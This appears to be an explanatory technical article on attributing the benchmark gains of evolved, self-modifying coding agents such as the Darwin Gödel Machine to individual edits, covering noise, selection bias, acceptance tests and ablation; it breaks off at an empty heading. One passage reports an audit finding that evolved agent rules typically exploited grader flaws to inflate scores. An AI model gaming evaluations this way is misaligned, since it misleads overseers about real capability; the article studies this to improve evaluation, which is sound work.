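# Attributing an evolved agent's benchmark gains to specific mutations

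## Evolved agents, mutations and the question of what caused a gain

An AI agent uses a language model to work on a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Everything in the agent other than the model is the harness, which includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, the memory it can consult and the code that controls the whole agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness a scaffold. A better harness can raise an agent's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, even if the underlying language model (the base model) does not change.

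People used to write harnesses by hand. Researchers now also have language models write them, using a search modelled on biological evolution. A program makes many altered copies of an agent, tests them, and builds further on the ones that do well. A successful run produces an agent that scores higher than the original, and a record of the edits that turned one into the other. It is rarely possible to tell from the scores alone which edits caused the gain, and some may have had no effect or made the agent worse.

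### The evolutionary loop

A run usually starts from a single agent, the seed. Each agent the run produces is called a variant, and the archive stores the variants, each with its score and parent. In each round, the search program picks a parent from the archive, usually favoring high scorers, and a language model edits the parent's prompt or code to produce a child. This edit is called a mutation, and the system records it as a diff, a list of the lines added and deleted. The program then runs the child on a set of tasks, called the search set, and stores it in the archive with its score. The child may become a parent in later rounds.

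The score is usually pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves at its first attempt. Language models are partly random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and careful studies average over repeated runs. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this average Avg@k, for k runs, and uses Pass@k for the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs. One of its unevolved agents averaged 65.9% over eight runs of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once. The paper also compares the seed with the final variant on a held-out set of tasks that never influence the search.

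Earlier systems have evolved both prompts and code. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse et al., 2023) evolved a population of prompts, along with the instructions a language model used to alter them. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a fixed "meta agent" wrote new agents in Python, drawing on an archive of earlier ones.

Coding agents are slightly confusing because they are made of code and also write it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code written for a task, such as a patch that fixes a bug in somebody's software, from edits to the agent itself, which stay in effect for later tasks. Only edits to the agent are mutations.

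### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the loop to agents that edit themselves. The parent is a coding agent, so it can change its own code to produce a new agent. The base model in their main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from October 2024, with its weights frozen. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent receives a real issue report from an open-source Python project and must change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) ran for 80 iterations and tried to create one new agent in each.

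To choose a parent, the DGM gives every agent in the archive a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's score and $n$ the number of its working children. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four children the weight is down to 0.1, and a childless agent at 20% gets about 0.05. So good scorers have an advantage that shrinks as their families grow, and weak agents keep a small chance.

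To choose the parent's next change, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, with instructions to keep it general rather than specific to that task. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child. The child is first tested on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and then on 50 more if it passes. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it is tested on another 140. Any child that still works as a code editor joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

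The best agent from this run solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the seed. Both figures are pass@1 on tasks from the search set. Zhang and colleagues also report a gain on a second coding benchmark, Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

Two of the edits behind that agent concern the tool for viewing and changing files. The seed's version could only show or overwrite whole files. One diff added an optional pair of line numbers to the viewing command, so that the agent could see only lines 200 to 240 of a long file, for example. A later diff, built on the first, added editing by string replacement. The agent supplies the exact old text and the new text, and the tool makes the swap only if the old text occurs exactly once. The same diff deleted the command for overwriting an existing file. "The string-replacement edit" therefore both adds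 an ability and removes one, and anyone testing it has to decide whether to treat the two changes together.

Both edits look sensible, but the 30-point gain may not be their effect, or even the combined effect of all the edits on the way to the best agent. In Zhang and colleagues' controls, the best score was 23.0% without the archive and 39.0% with the seed doing all the editing. These controls switch off parts of the search procedure, so they don't measure the contribution of any single edit.

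*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalyzes the public logs and finds that individual edits gained little compared with the overall curve. On the SWE-bench run, a child scored on average 1.1 points above its parent. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6. The paper then simulates the run with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as the real ones seemed to. The median best score across these simulations was 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Because the simulation took its settings from the same logs, it shows only that selection among edits with no average benefit would be enough to produce such a curve. That is still a good reason not to credit an edit merely because a winning agent contains it.

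### Four meanings of "caused the gain"

Attribution is difficult partly because "this edit caused the gain" can mean at least four things, each requiring a different comparison. Here, $f(S)$ is the expected score of the seed with a set of edits $S$ applied, and $E$ is the set of all edits in the final variant.

The claim that an edit $e$ caused a gain can mean that the final variant needs $e$. The removal effect, $f(E) - f(E \setminus \{e\})$, measures how much the score falls when $e$ is removed and everything else stays in place. The claim can also mean that $e$ alone would have helped the seed, which the addition effect, $f(\{e\}) - f(\varnothing)$, measures. Or it can mean that the score rose when $e$ arrived. The difference between the child's score and its parent's, $f(P \cup \{e\}) - f(P)$, measures this, where $P$ is the set of edits the parent already had. Finally, it can mean that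 the search would have failed without $e$. The measure is then the probability that the search reaches a given score with $e$ available, minus the probability that it does so with $e$ barred.

A hypothetical run without noise shows how much answers about what caused a gain can differ. The seed agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. It reads whole files, and long files fill up its context, the limited text the model can take in at once. An edit that makes the agent summarise its older messages raises the score to 28. The next edit lets it view files by line range. A full context is no longer a problem by then, and the agent sometimes guesses the wrong lines, so the score falls to 27. The language model that reads the logs finds these wrong guesses and proposes a code-search tool that returns the right lines directly, which raises the score to 40. Did line-range viewing cause the gain?

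| Question about line-range viewing | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the final variant need it? | Final variant with it: 40. Without it: 40. | No, the removal effect is 0 |
| Would it alone have helped the seed? | Seed with it: 26. Without it: 20. | Yes, the addition effect is 6 |
| Did the score rise when it arrived? | Child: 27. Parent: 28. | No, the score fell by 1 |
| Would the search have failed without it? | Reruns from that point that reach 40: 7 of 10 with it, 0 of 10 with it barred. | Very probably |

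All of these answers are correct, even though someone who ran only the removal test would conclude that the edit was useless and someone who reran the search would conclude that it was indispensable.

If every edit added a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the removal effect, the addition effect and the change on arrival would all equal that number. They differ when edits interact, which biologists call epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a study in evolutionary biology, explains that later mutations depend on earlier ones when a mutation helps only in the presence of another, but not when mutations act independently. In agent searches, an early edit can also affect later ones even if the points do add up. The parent's failures shape the next proposal, its score affects its chance of selection, and in the DGM the parent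 also writes the next edit, so a change that makes it better at programming agents could raise its descendants' scores without raising its own.

How much the search depends on an edit is the hardest of the four to observe, and the clearest evidence that it can differ from the edit's effect on the score comes from kinds of evolution that need less compute. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, distinguish an actualizing event, which confers the new trait or score, from a potentiating event, which makes a later success more likely. They evolved small computer programs, restarted the evolution 100 times from every generation of three successful runs, and counted how often it found a perfect solution. In one run, the share of restarts that succeeded jumped from 1% at generation 38 to 40% at generation 39, while the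 best program's score stayed at 75%. They also cite an experiment on digital organisms in which a single harmful mutation raised the chance of a later trait by 64 percentage points. Neither case involved language models. In ADAS, Hu and colleagues describe something similar on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The best agent combined three ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first, but nobody reran the search without those ideas.

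"Without the edit" is also ambiguous when the search can find the same change again. Early in the DGM run, according to He, three different failures each led to a proposal to let the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Blocking one of the resulting diffs would probably have delayed the search a little, but blocking the idea in every form might have set it back much more.

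### Who needs the answer

People who build these systems want an answer while the run is still going, so they naturally measure the change in score when an edit is added. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that pairs every edit with a written prediction of the tasks it should fix and those it might break, then confirms or reverts the edit after the next round of tests. Judging a round of edits only by its total score can hide the effect of each one. *DynaHarness* (2026), on robot agents, describes a rejected round with two changes, one of which had raised the success rate on a group of microwave tasks from 0% to 25%. Based on the total alone, the developers would have kept or reverted both changes. By comparing results for each task group, they were able to keep the useful change and revert the other.

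A researcher who wants to reuse an edit in a different agent is asking something closer to the addition effect, though the new agent is neither the old seed nor the old final variant. The edit may have worked only in combination with others. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a rise from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 after evolution added seven skills to a harness, but it calls its account of the gain exploratory because the search had selected the skills together. A researcher who copies one of the seven cannot tell from this result whether it will bring any of the gain. If it doesn't, the researcher has wasted engineering work and has one more part of the harness to maintain.

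Reviewers have more to lose because they have to decide whether to trust a variant. The DGM's archive gives them a traceable record of each change, which Zhang and colleagues list among their safeguards, but the record doesn't show what each change did. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) audited large published gains from agent evolution by giving the unevolved agent only the one rule that seemed most responsible for the gain. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain, which is clear evidence of its addition effect. But the rule typically exploited a flaw in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A reviewer who had checked only whether the edit caused the gain would have been right that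 it did, but would still have approved an agent hardly better than the unevolved one.

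## Measured gains, noise and selection of the best scorer

All four meanings of "caused the gain" compare expected scores, which a benchmark run can only estimate. Two estimates can differ by several points even if the agents are equally good, so one has to establish that there was a gain, and how large it was, before asking which edit caused it. This is harder than usual for evolved agents because the search tests many variants and reports the highest score.

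### Noise from the runs and noise from the tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent is rerun unchanged. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores varied just as much at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different solutions.

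Some tasks contribute much more of this noise than others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an unchanged coding agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Repeated runs don't reveal a second source of error, which is that the tasks are themselves a sample. Another 500 bug reports might have suited the agent better or worse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. If an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks $k$ times, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error) is

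$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}{N}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ is the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term. With one run per task, the two variances add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true score, and the formula becomes the binomial standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks, the number the DGM used in its main test, the standard error is 6.3 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 52%.

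Anyone who claims that an edit helps with fixing bugs in general, rather than only on these 60 tasks, has to account for the task term.

### Comparing parent and child task by task

A parent and its child usually attempt the same tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. This paired comparison scores each task +1 if only the child solves it, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that are too hard or too easy for both agents then add no noise. If the results differ on a share $d$ of the tasks, the variance of the score difference is about $d/N$, compared with $2p(1-p)/N$ without pairing.

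In He's reanalysis of the DGM's logs, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, so $d$ is roughly 0.22. That is less than half the unpaired figure, which is 0.48 at a 40% score. This agrees with Wang's rule of thumb, derived from more than 100,000 pairs of models, that pairing roughly halves the variance.

Pairing works better when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one run per model can distinguish two models at the 5% level only if they differ by about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated runs lowers it to 2 to 4. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that for two models trained from the same starting point, the error from the choice of tasks was a sixth of the error from variation between runs. The pattern is probably similar for a parent and child agent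 that share a base model and most of their code. If so, repeating the same tasks is a good first use of the budget.

### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose an edit truly raises the score by $\delta$. A test at the 5% level detects it if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time (the usual target for statistical power), $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting $\delta = 2.80 \cdot SE$ and solving for the number of runs per agent gives

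$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

without pairing. At a 50% pass rate and an effect of one point, $n$ is about 39,000. Both agents would need 78 passes through SWE-bench Verified, and strictly speaking even those passes would settle the effect only on its 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, so testing this one edit would cost about $460,000, some twenty times as much as the search that produced it.

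Pairing replaces $2p(1-p)$ with $d$. The table uses the 0.22 from the DGM's logs and the same price per task.

| True effect | Runs per agent, unpaired | Runs per agent, paired | Cost of the paired test, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 180 | $2,100 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 700 | $8,200 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,400 | $51,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 17,600 | $205,000 |

The average child in the DGM run scored 1.1 points above its parent. Most single edits therefore probably have effects too small to detect with any test that the builders of such systems would pay for, although experiments that pool runs across many edits can detect smaller effects. A 30-point gain between the seed and the final variant is much easier to confirm, so it makes sense to test that first. Harness-Delta Attribution, one of the methods for dividing up a gain, also starts with a significance test.

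### The best of many noisy scores

Choosing the highest scorer turns random error into a systematic overstatement. If 80 variants all have a true score of 40%, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 6.3 points, the highest score will be on average 2.43 standard errors above the true score. The best variant would therefore score about 55%, or 15 points more than its true score.

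For the DGM's run on SWE-bench, 15 points overstates the expected lead. Only 51.3% of its agents could still edit code, which leaves about 41 serious candidates and lowers the expected lead to 14 points. The variants also attempted the same tasks, so they shared much of the error from the choice of tasks. One combination tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, below the binomial standard error of 2.1. If the same ratio holds for 60 tasks, the best of 80 equal variants would lead by about 11 points.

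Real variants also differ in skill, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If their true scores have standard deviation $\tau$ around an average $\mu$, and the measurement error is $\sigma$, the best guess for a variant with score $s$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

With $\mu$ = 40%, $\tau$ = 5 points and $\sigma$ = 6.3 points, a variant that scores 55% probably has a true score of about 46%. The lead shrinks less when the variants' true scores differ more or the test is less noisy.

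The DGM's staged evaluation offers some protection against lucky scores. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold for the third stage with the noise of preliminary runs in mind, and that stage tests promising variants on 140 new tasks. But the final score also includes the 60 tasks used to decide promotion. If luck added 10 points to the score on those, it still adds about 3 to the score on all 200. The 60 tasks also come from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so an edit that improves performance on these two could get a variant promoted without helping much on other projects.

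### The DGM's Polyglot score

Polyglot provides a direct check because Zhang and colleagues measured the same agents twice. On the random subset of at most 50 tasks used in the search, the seed scored 14.0% and the best agent 38.0%. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the seed scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The measured gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5.

Chance could explain the best agent's drop of 7.3 points. On 50 tasks, the measured score of an agent with a true score of 30.7% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the agent would score 38% or more about one time in six. Selection makes such a result much more likely. The highest measured score among just five such agents would on average be 7.6 points above their true score, and the DGM had up to 80 agents to choose from. The seed's score hardly changed, as one would expect of an agent not selected for its score.

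The DGM may also have fitted its edits to the subset, since it proposed them after reading logs of failures on those tasks. Running the best agent several more times on the 50 tasks would help distinguish this from luck. An average of about 31% would mean the original 38% was luck, while an average near 38% would mean the agent really was better on those tasks than on the rest.

The remaining 16.5 points are more than four standard errors, so the agent did improve, even though the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole search on Polyglot and report an average of 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The procedure therefore gives similar results each time, but repeating it doesn't remove the overstatement, because each search again selects a top scorer whose score is partly luck. The average is close to the subset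 score, not the full-benchmark score.

### Evolved harnesses against random sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that this kind of noise can hide whether evolution helps. The paper compared two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, with random sampling, in which a language model writes many harnesses without seeing earlier ones and the best scorer is selected.

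The harnesses answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and could call the base model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The search set was 30 questions from 2024, which every harness attempted three times, giving 90 graded answers. The held-out set was 30 questions from 2025. ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 harnesses, ADAS up to 90 (including repeated tests of harnesses it was debugging) and random sampling 50. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues wrote a simple harness by hand that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

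Harnesses from all three searches scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions. The majority vote's score fell by only about 5 points, so harder questions probably explain only part of the decline. On the held-out set, the majority vote beat every harness the searches found.

Gideoni and colleagues then ran the selected harnesses ten times instead of three. Their scores on the 2024 questions fell, although neither the harnesses nor the questions had changed, so the original scores must have been partly luck. Random sampling had looked like the best of the three searches, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. The probability that ShinkaEvolve's harness beats the randomly sampled one in a single run of each was 0.49. This figure compares only the harnesses that the searches selected, so it doesn't show that the two methods would do equally well over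 many searches. But the evidence gives no reason to credit evolution with the result.

The amount of noise is consistent with this account. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question. Because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the standard deviation with three runs is about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good harnesses would then score about 5 points above their average by luck, which is roughly the part of the drop that harder questions don't explain.

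Sixty runs per question for every harness would cost over 20 times as much as the usual three, so they recommend an evaluation cascade. The search first gives every harness a short test and then retests only the most promising ones. With 50 harnesses, 90 answers each in the first round and 300 each for the top ten, the total is 7,500 answers, compared with 15,000 if all 50 took the longer test. However, a good harness can score poorly by chance in the first round and never be retested.

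Their other remedy is to choose among the retested harnesses by probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a harness beats one run of every rival. In their example, one harness always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic harness has the higher average, 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90% of the time. The calculation reuses the repeated runs, so it needs almost no extra computation. However, it measures something different from the removal and addition effects, which compare average scores. An edit can raise a harness's probability of dominance while lowering its average.

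With both remedies, random sampling found a harness that beat all the earlier ones and performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Rules for accepting an edit

Retesting the final winner comes too late to correct the many decisions made during the search. Many systems keep an edit whenever the measured score goes up, which amounts to running hundreds of significance tests with no threshold. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that solved school mathematics problems, while a separate model proposed edits to their prompts. The search used 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had helped. When no large improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. A lineage from such a run would contain many edits that were accepted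 by chance.

PACE replaces the simple rule with a paired test in the form of a bet. The test starts with a stake of 1 and uses only the problems where parent and child get different results. The stake grows by half each time the child wins and shrinks by half each time the parent wins. The system accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20. If the edit is useless, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops. Eight straight wins are enough, as are eleven wins and two losses. The typical DGM edit, with seven tasks fixed and six broken, would end with a stake of about 0.27.

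When ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that an edit could remove, PACE accepted that edit and no others. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule, because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. But it is less sensitive to small gains. With these settings, the stake tends to grow only if the child wins more than 63% of the problems on which it and its parent differ. An edit that adds 1.1 points and changes the result on 22% of tasks wins only about 52% of those tasks, so PACE would nearly always reject it.

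The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so a run with 80 useless edits could produce up to four false acceptances on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a way to limit the error over a whole run by giving each successive test a smaller share of a fixed total error allowance. The 80th test gets about 1/3,000 of the first test's share, so late edits need much stronger evidence. *SAGE* (2026) likewise accepts an edit only if the task-by-task results are unlikely to be noise. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent dropped one of its own edits because the gain never exceeded two standard errors and did not reappear on held-out tasks.

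A good total can also hide damage to tasks that the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule with two conditions. Improvement on previously failed tasks must add at least $\tau$ to the overall score, and success rates on previously solved tasks must change by no more than $\delta$ on average, in either direction. The rule then assumes the worst, that the whole permitted change is a loss, and accepts the edit only if

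$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

where $Z$ is the measured failure rate and the $\varepsilon$ terms are margins for measurement error. If the margins hold, every accepted edit is a real improvement, and the guaranteed gains add up over the run.

This assumption makes the rule useless for strong agents. If $\delta$ is 0.25, an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks can never pass, because fixing all its failures would add only 20 points and the rule subtracts 20 for possible losses. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which subtracts the losses measured for the edit, plus a margin.

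Both versions require many runs. Parent and child each attempt every task $m$ times, so with 50 failed and 50 solved tasks and $m = 3$, one candidate takes 600 runs, ten times as many as the DGM's 60-task test. The formal guarantee requires far more runs under the paper's basic error bound: measuring one agent's success rate on a single task to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, so testing both agents on all 100 tasks takes nearly 150,000 runs per candidate. The paper discusses tighter bounds that might reduce this number.

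Cai and colleagues tested a related rule, with a different statistical bound, on harnesses for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. The rule accepted only 2 of 288 proposed changes. When they retested the candidates on other tasks, with three runs each, between 26% and 39% met the target, depending on how the system had generated them, though some probably did so by luck. But one rejected candidate solved the new tasks in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 of 168 for the agent it would have replaced, and the improvement passed a strict statistical test. In the original test on 48 tasks, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, above the required 5, but the lower confidence bound was only 3.8.

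## Removing and adding edits: diff-level ablation

Once repeated runs have confirmed that the final variant beats the seed, the most direct way to find out which edits matter is to build agents that lack some of them and compare the scores. Researchers call this ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with the rest of the system held fixed. If the comparison also changes the model, the task subset or the token budget, the difference in score no longer measures the effect of that component alone.

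### Splitting the diff and building the variants

The researcher first divides the diff between the seed and the final variant into edits that make sense on their own. The run's own mutations are a natural starting point, but they can be too large or too small. The DGM's string-replacement mutation added one way of editing files and deleted another. Removing only the new method would produce an agent that can change existing files only through shell commands, a handicap that neither the seed nor the final variant has. Its low score would exaggerate the value of string replacement, so it is safer to treat the two changes as one edit.

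*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) describes a system that makes changes easier to split. It keeps prompts, tools, memory and control code in separate files, and it saves each logical change as its own commit, which developers can undo separately. But the changes from one round included eight new rules for the agent, which would have to be split further to find out which rule helped.

The changes in a diff can usually be grouped in many ways, and some groupings will give a neat result by chance. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their groupings before scoring anything. They defined two groups of changes for each of eight evolved agents, listed the files and dependencies each group needed, and then reported all 16 results.

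Dependencies between edits limit which variants can exist. One edit may call a function that another defines, or change lines that another added. If edit B needs edit A, the researcher can't add B alone to the seed or remove A alone from the final variant. The researcher can still measure what B adds to a seed that already has A, and how removing both edits affects the final variant. Three independent edits allow eight combinations, including the seed and the final variant, but only four work if B needs A and C needs B.

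Each reduced variant must still run, because a crash on start-up scores zero but shows only that other code needed the missing part. *EvoCast* (2026), which describes a system that evolves forecasting programs, ties every ablation to a specific region of code and specifies which inputs and outputs must stay the same. Only variants that complete a valid evaluation count as evidence. If an ablation barely changes the score, the system labels the mechanism "weak or uncertain", which is sensible because a noisy test cannot show that an edit has no effect.

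All the variants need to be scored with the same model version, tasks, time limits and number of runs. The final variant needs new runs too, because its score from the search is partly luck. If luck added 4 points, comparing the other variants against that score would make even a useless edit appear to have added 4 points.

### Removal and addition effects

An edit's removal effect is the drop in benchmark score when the edit is removed from the final variant, and its addition effect is the rise in score when that edit alone is added to the seed. A developer needs to know the removal effect before deleting code from a finished agent. Measuring either effect for ten separable edits requires testing ten new variants and remeasuring the agent they started from.

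Removal effects can be small even when the edits matter. The seven skills that evolution added in *DarwinX* all make the agent define and check what a finished task should look like. If any six do this well enough, each skill's removal effect will be close to zero, although removing all seven might eliminate the whole gain. Addition effects can also understate an edit's importance, because an edit that depends on others may do nothing when added to the seed alone.

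In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured addition effects for agents that control simulated robots by putting single edits into the original agent and running each version three times on held-out episodes. Two search methods had improved MapGPT, a navigation agent, by 5.6 and 6.6 points. In each case, one edit produced most or all of the gain by itself, adding 5.7 and 5.2 points respectively, while the other edits each added between −3.6 and +0.3.

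Both successful edits made the agent less sensitive to small errors in measured elevation. One also changed how the agent describes directions. Since the other search got a similar gain without that change, the tolerance for elevation errors probably caused the gains, but testing the two halves of the edit separately would be more convincing.

The same experiment was less informative for ExploreEQA, an agent that explores a building to answer questions. Its four edits changed the score by 2.0, 1.7, 0.7 and −0.6 points. But the confidence interval for the full gain of 3.3 points included zero, so it isn't clear that there was a real gain to divide among the edits.

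### Edits that are hard to remove

When removing an edit breaks the program, a researcher can replace the edit with a neutral stand-in. Suppose an evolved agent sends each draft solution to a second model for criticism, and later code expects a reply. A stand-in could always return "check your work again". The agent would still get an extra turn but no specific criticism, so comparing it with the original agent would show whether the specific criticism helped. Deleting the step would measure the combined effect of the criticism and the extra turn.

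Stand-ins are also useful for prompts and memory, where removing text doesn't cause a crash. An agent that receives a lesson from an earlier attempt may do better because of the lesson, or because the text happens to contain a useful file name or command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points to SkillEvolBench, a benchmark that controls for this by giving one agent no lesson and another the raw record of the earlier attempt. If the raw record works as well as the lesson, summarising it added little.

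A stand-in can itself lower the score. A fake tool that always returns an error would waste the agent's turns, and the agent could score worse than it would with no such tool. An easy check is to try two different stand-ins. If the agent's scores with them differ greatly, at least one isn't neutral.

When a feature is scattered over several files, all its parts belong to one edit, even if the search added them in different rounds. A new tool in AHE, for example, needs a description for the model, a Python function and an entry in the configuration file, and the system prompt may also include instructions on when to use it. If a researcher deletes only the function, the agent will keep trying to call a tool that no longer works. Deleting only the configuration entry avoids the failed calls, but leaves any instructions about the missing tool in the prompt. Searching the code and prompts for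 the tool's name finds most of the parts.

### Delta debugging

Testing edits one at a time can miss groups that matter only together, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Software engineers have a standard method for the similar problem of finding which of many changes made a program fail. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents ddmin, an algorithm that repeatedly discards changes while checking that the failure still occurs. An earlier draft of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, reports that ddmin reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line.

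For an evolved agent, the algorithm preserves a high score instead of a crash. It splits the edits into two halves and tests each half alone. If one half is enough for a high score, it discards the other and starts again. If neither is enough, it splits the edits into smaller groups, tests each group alone, and then tests all the edits except each group in turn. It stops when removing any one of the remaining edits would lose the high score.

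The table adapts an example from Zeller's draft, with eight edits of which 1, 7 and 8 are jointly necessary and sufficient.

| Edits included | High score? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 alone, 5–8 alone | No | Split into pairs |
| Each of the four pairs alone | No | Remove one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | No | Keep 1 and 2 for now |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | Yes | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 5 and 6 |
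| 1, 2, 7 or 8 alone | No | Remove one edit at a time |
| 2, 7, 8 | No | Keep 1 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 2 |
| 7 and 8, 1 and 8, 1 and 7 | No | Stop |

Running ddmin here takes 19 different tests, including the full and empty sets, compared with 256 for all combinations. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining edit would lose the high score. A smaller set that keeps the score may still exist, because ddmin doesn't try removing every pair or larger group. ddmin can also discard a useful edit. If two edits do the same job, it keeps only one, and which one depends on the order of the tests.

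*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) applied delta debugging to evolved programs. GenProg fixes bugs in C programs by deleting, inserting and swapping statements until the program passes all its tests. The first version to pass typically contains at least ten times as many changes as the fix needs. Some of the extra changes are harmless, such as a statement placed after the function has returned. Delta debugging reduced the patches to an average of 5.1 lines across 16 programs.

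GenProg splits the changes by the program's syntax tree instead of by line, so applying only some of them never leaves an unmatched bracket, although the program may still fail to compile for other reasons. The final patch is minimal only with respect to the tests, and Le Goues and colleagues used just a handful of tests per program. A benchmark has the same limitation, so ddmin will discard an edit that protects an agent from a problem that never comes up in the benchmark.

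Noise is a bigger problem for agents than for GenProg. Saarland University describes delta debugging as requiring only an automated test of whether the failure is present, and for GenProg that test usually gives the same answer every time. With an agent, the researcher has to turn a noisy score into a yes or no.

Suppose the final variant truly solves 50% of tasks, and ddmin accepts a reduced variant if it scores at least 45% in one run of 60 tasks. If the ratio of run-to-run noise to binomial error is the same as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench, the standard error is about 4.6 points. A variant that lacks only a useless edit would fail this test about one time in eight. A variant that lacks an edit worth 8 points would pass more than one time in four, and ddmin never restores a discarded edit. The algorithm also tries many subsets and accepts the first that passes, so it favors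 subsets that pass by chance.

With a threshold of 46% and five runs of the 60 tasks per test, both error rates fall to about 3%. At the DGM's cost of $350 per 60 tasks, the 19 tests would then cost about $33,000, compared with $22,000 for the search itself. The extra runs would still do little to help detect small effects. If ten edits are worth one point each, ddmin can discard three or four of them before a variant is likely to fail.

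### Ablation paths

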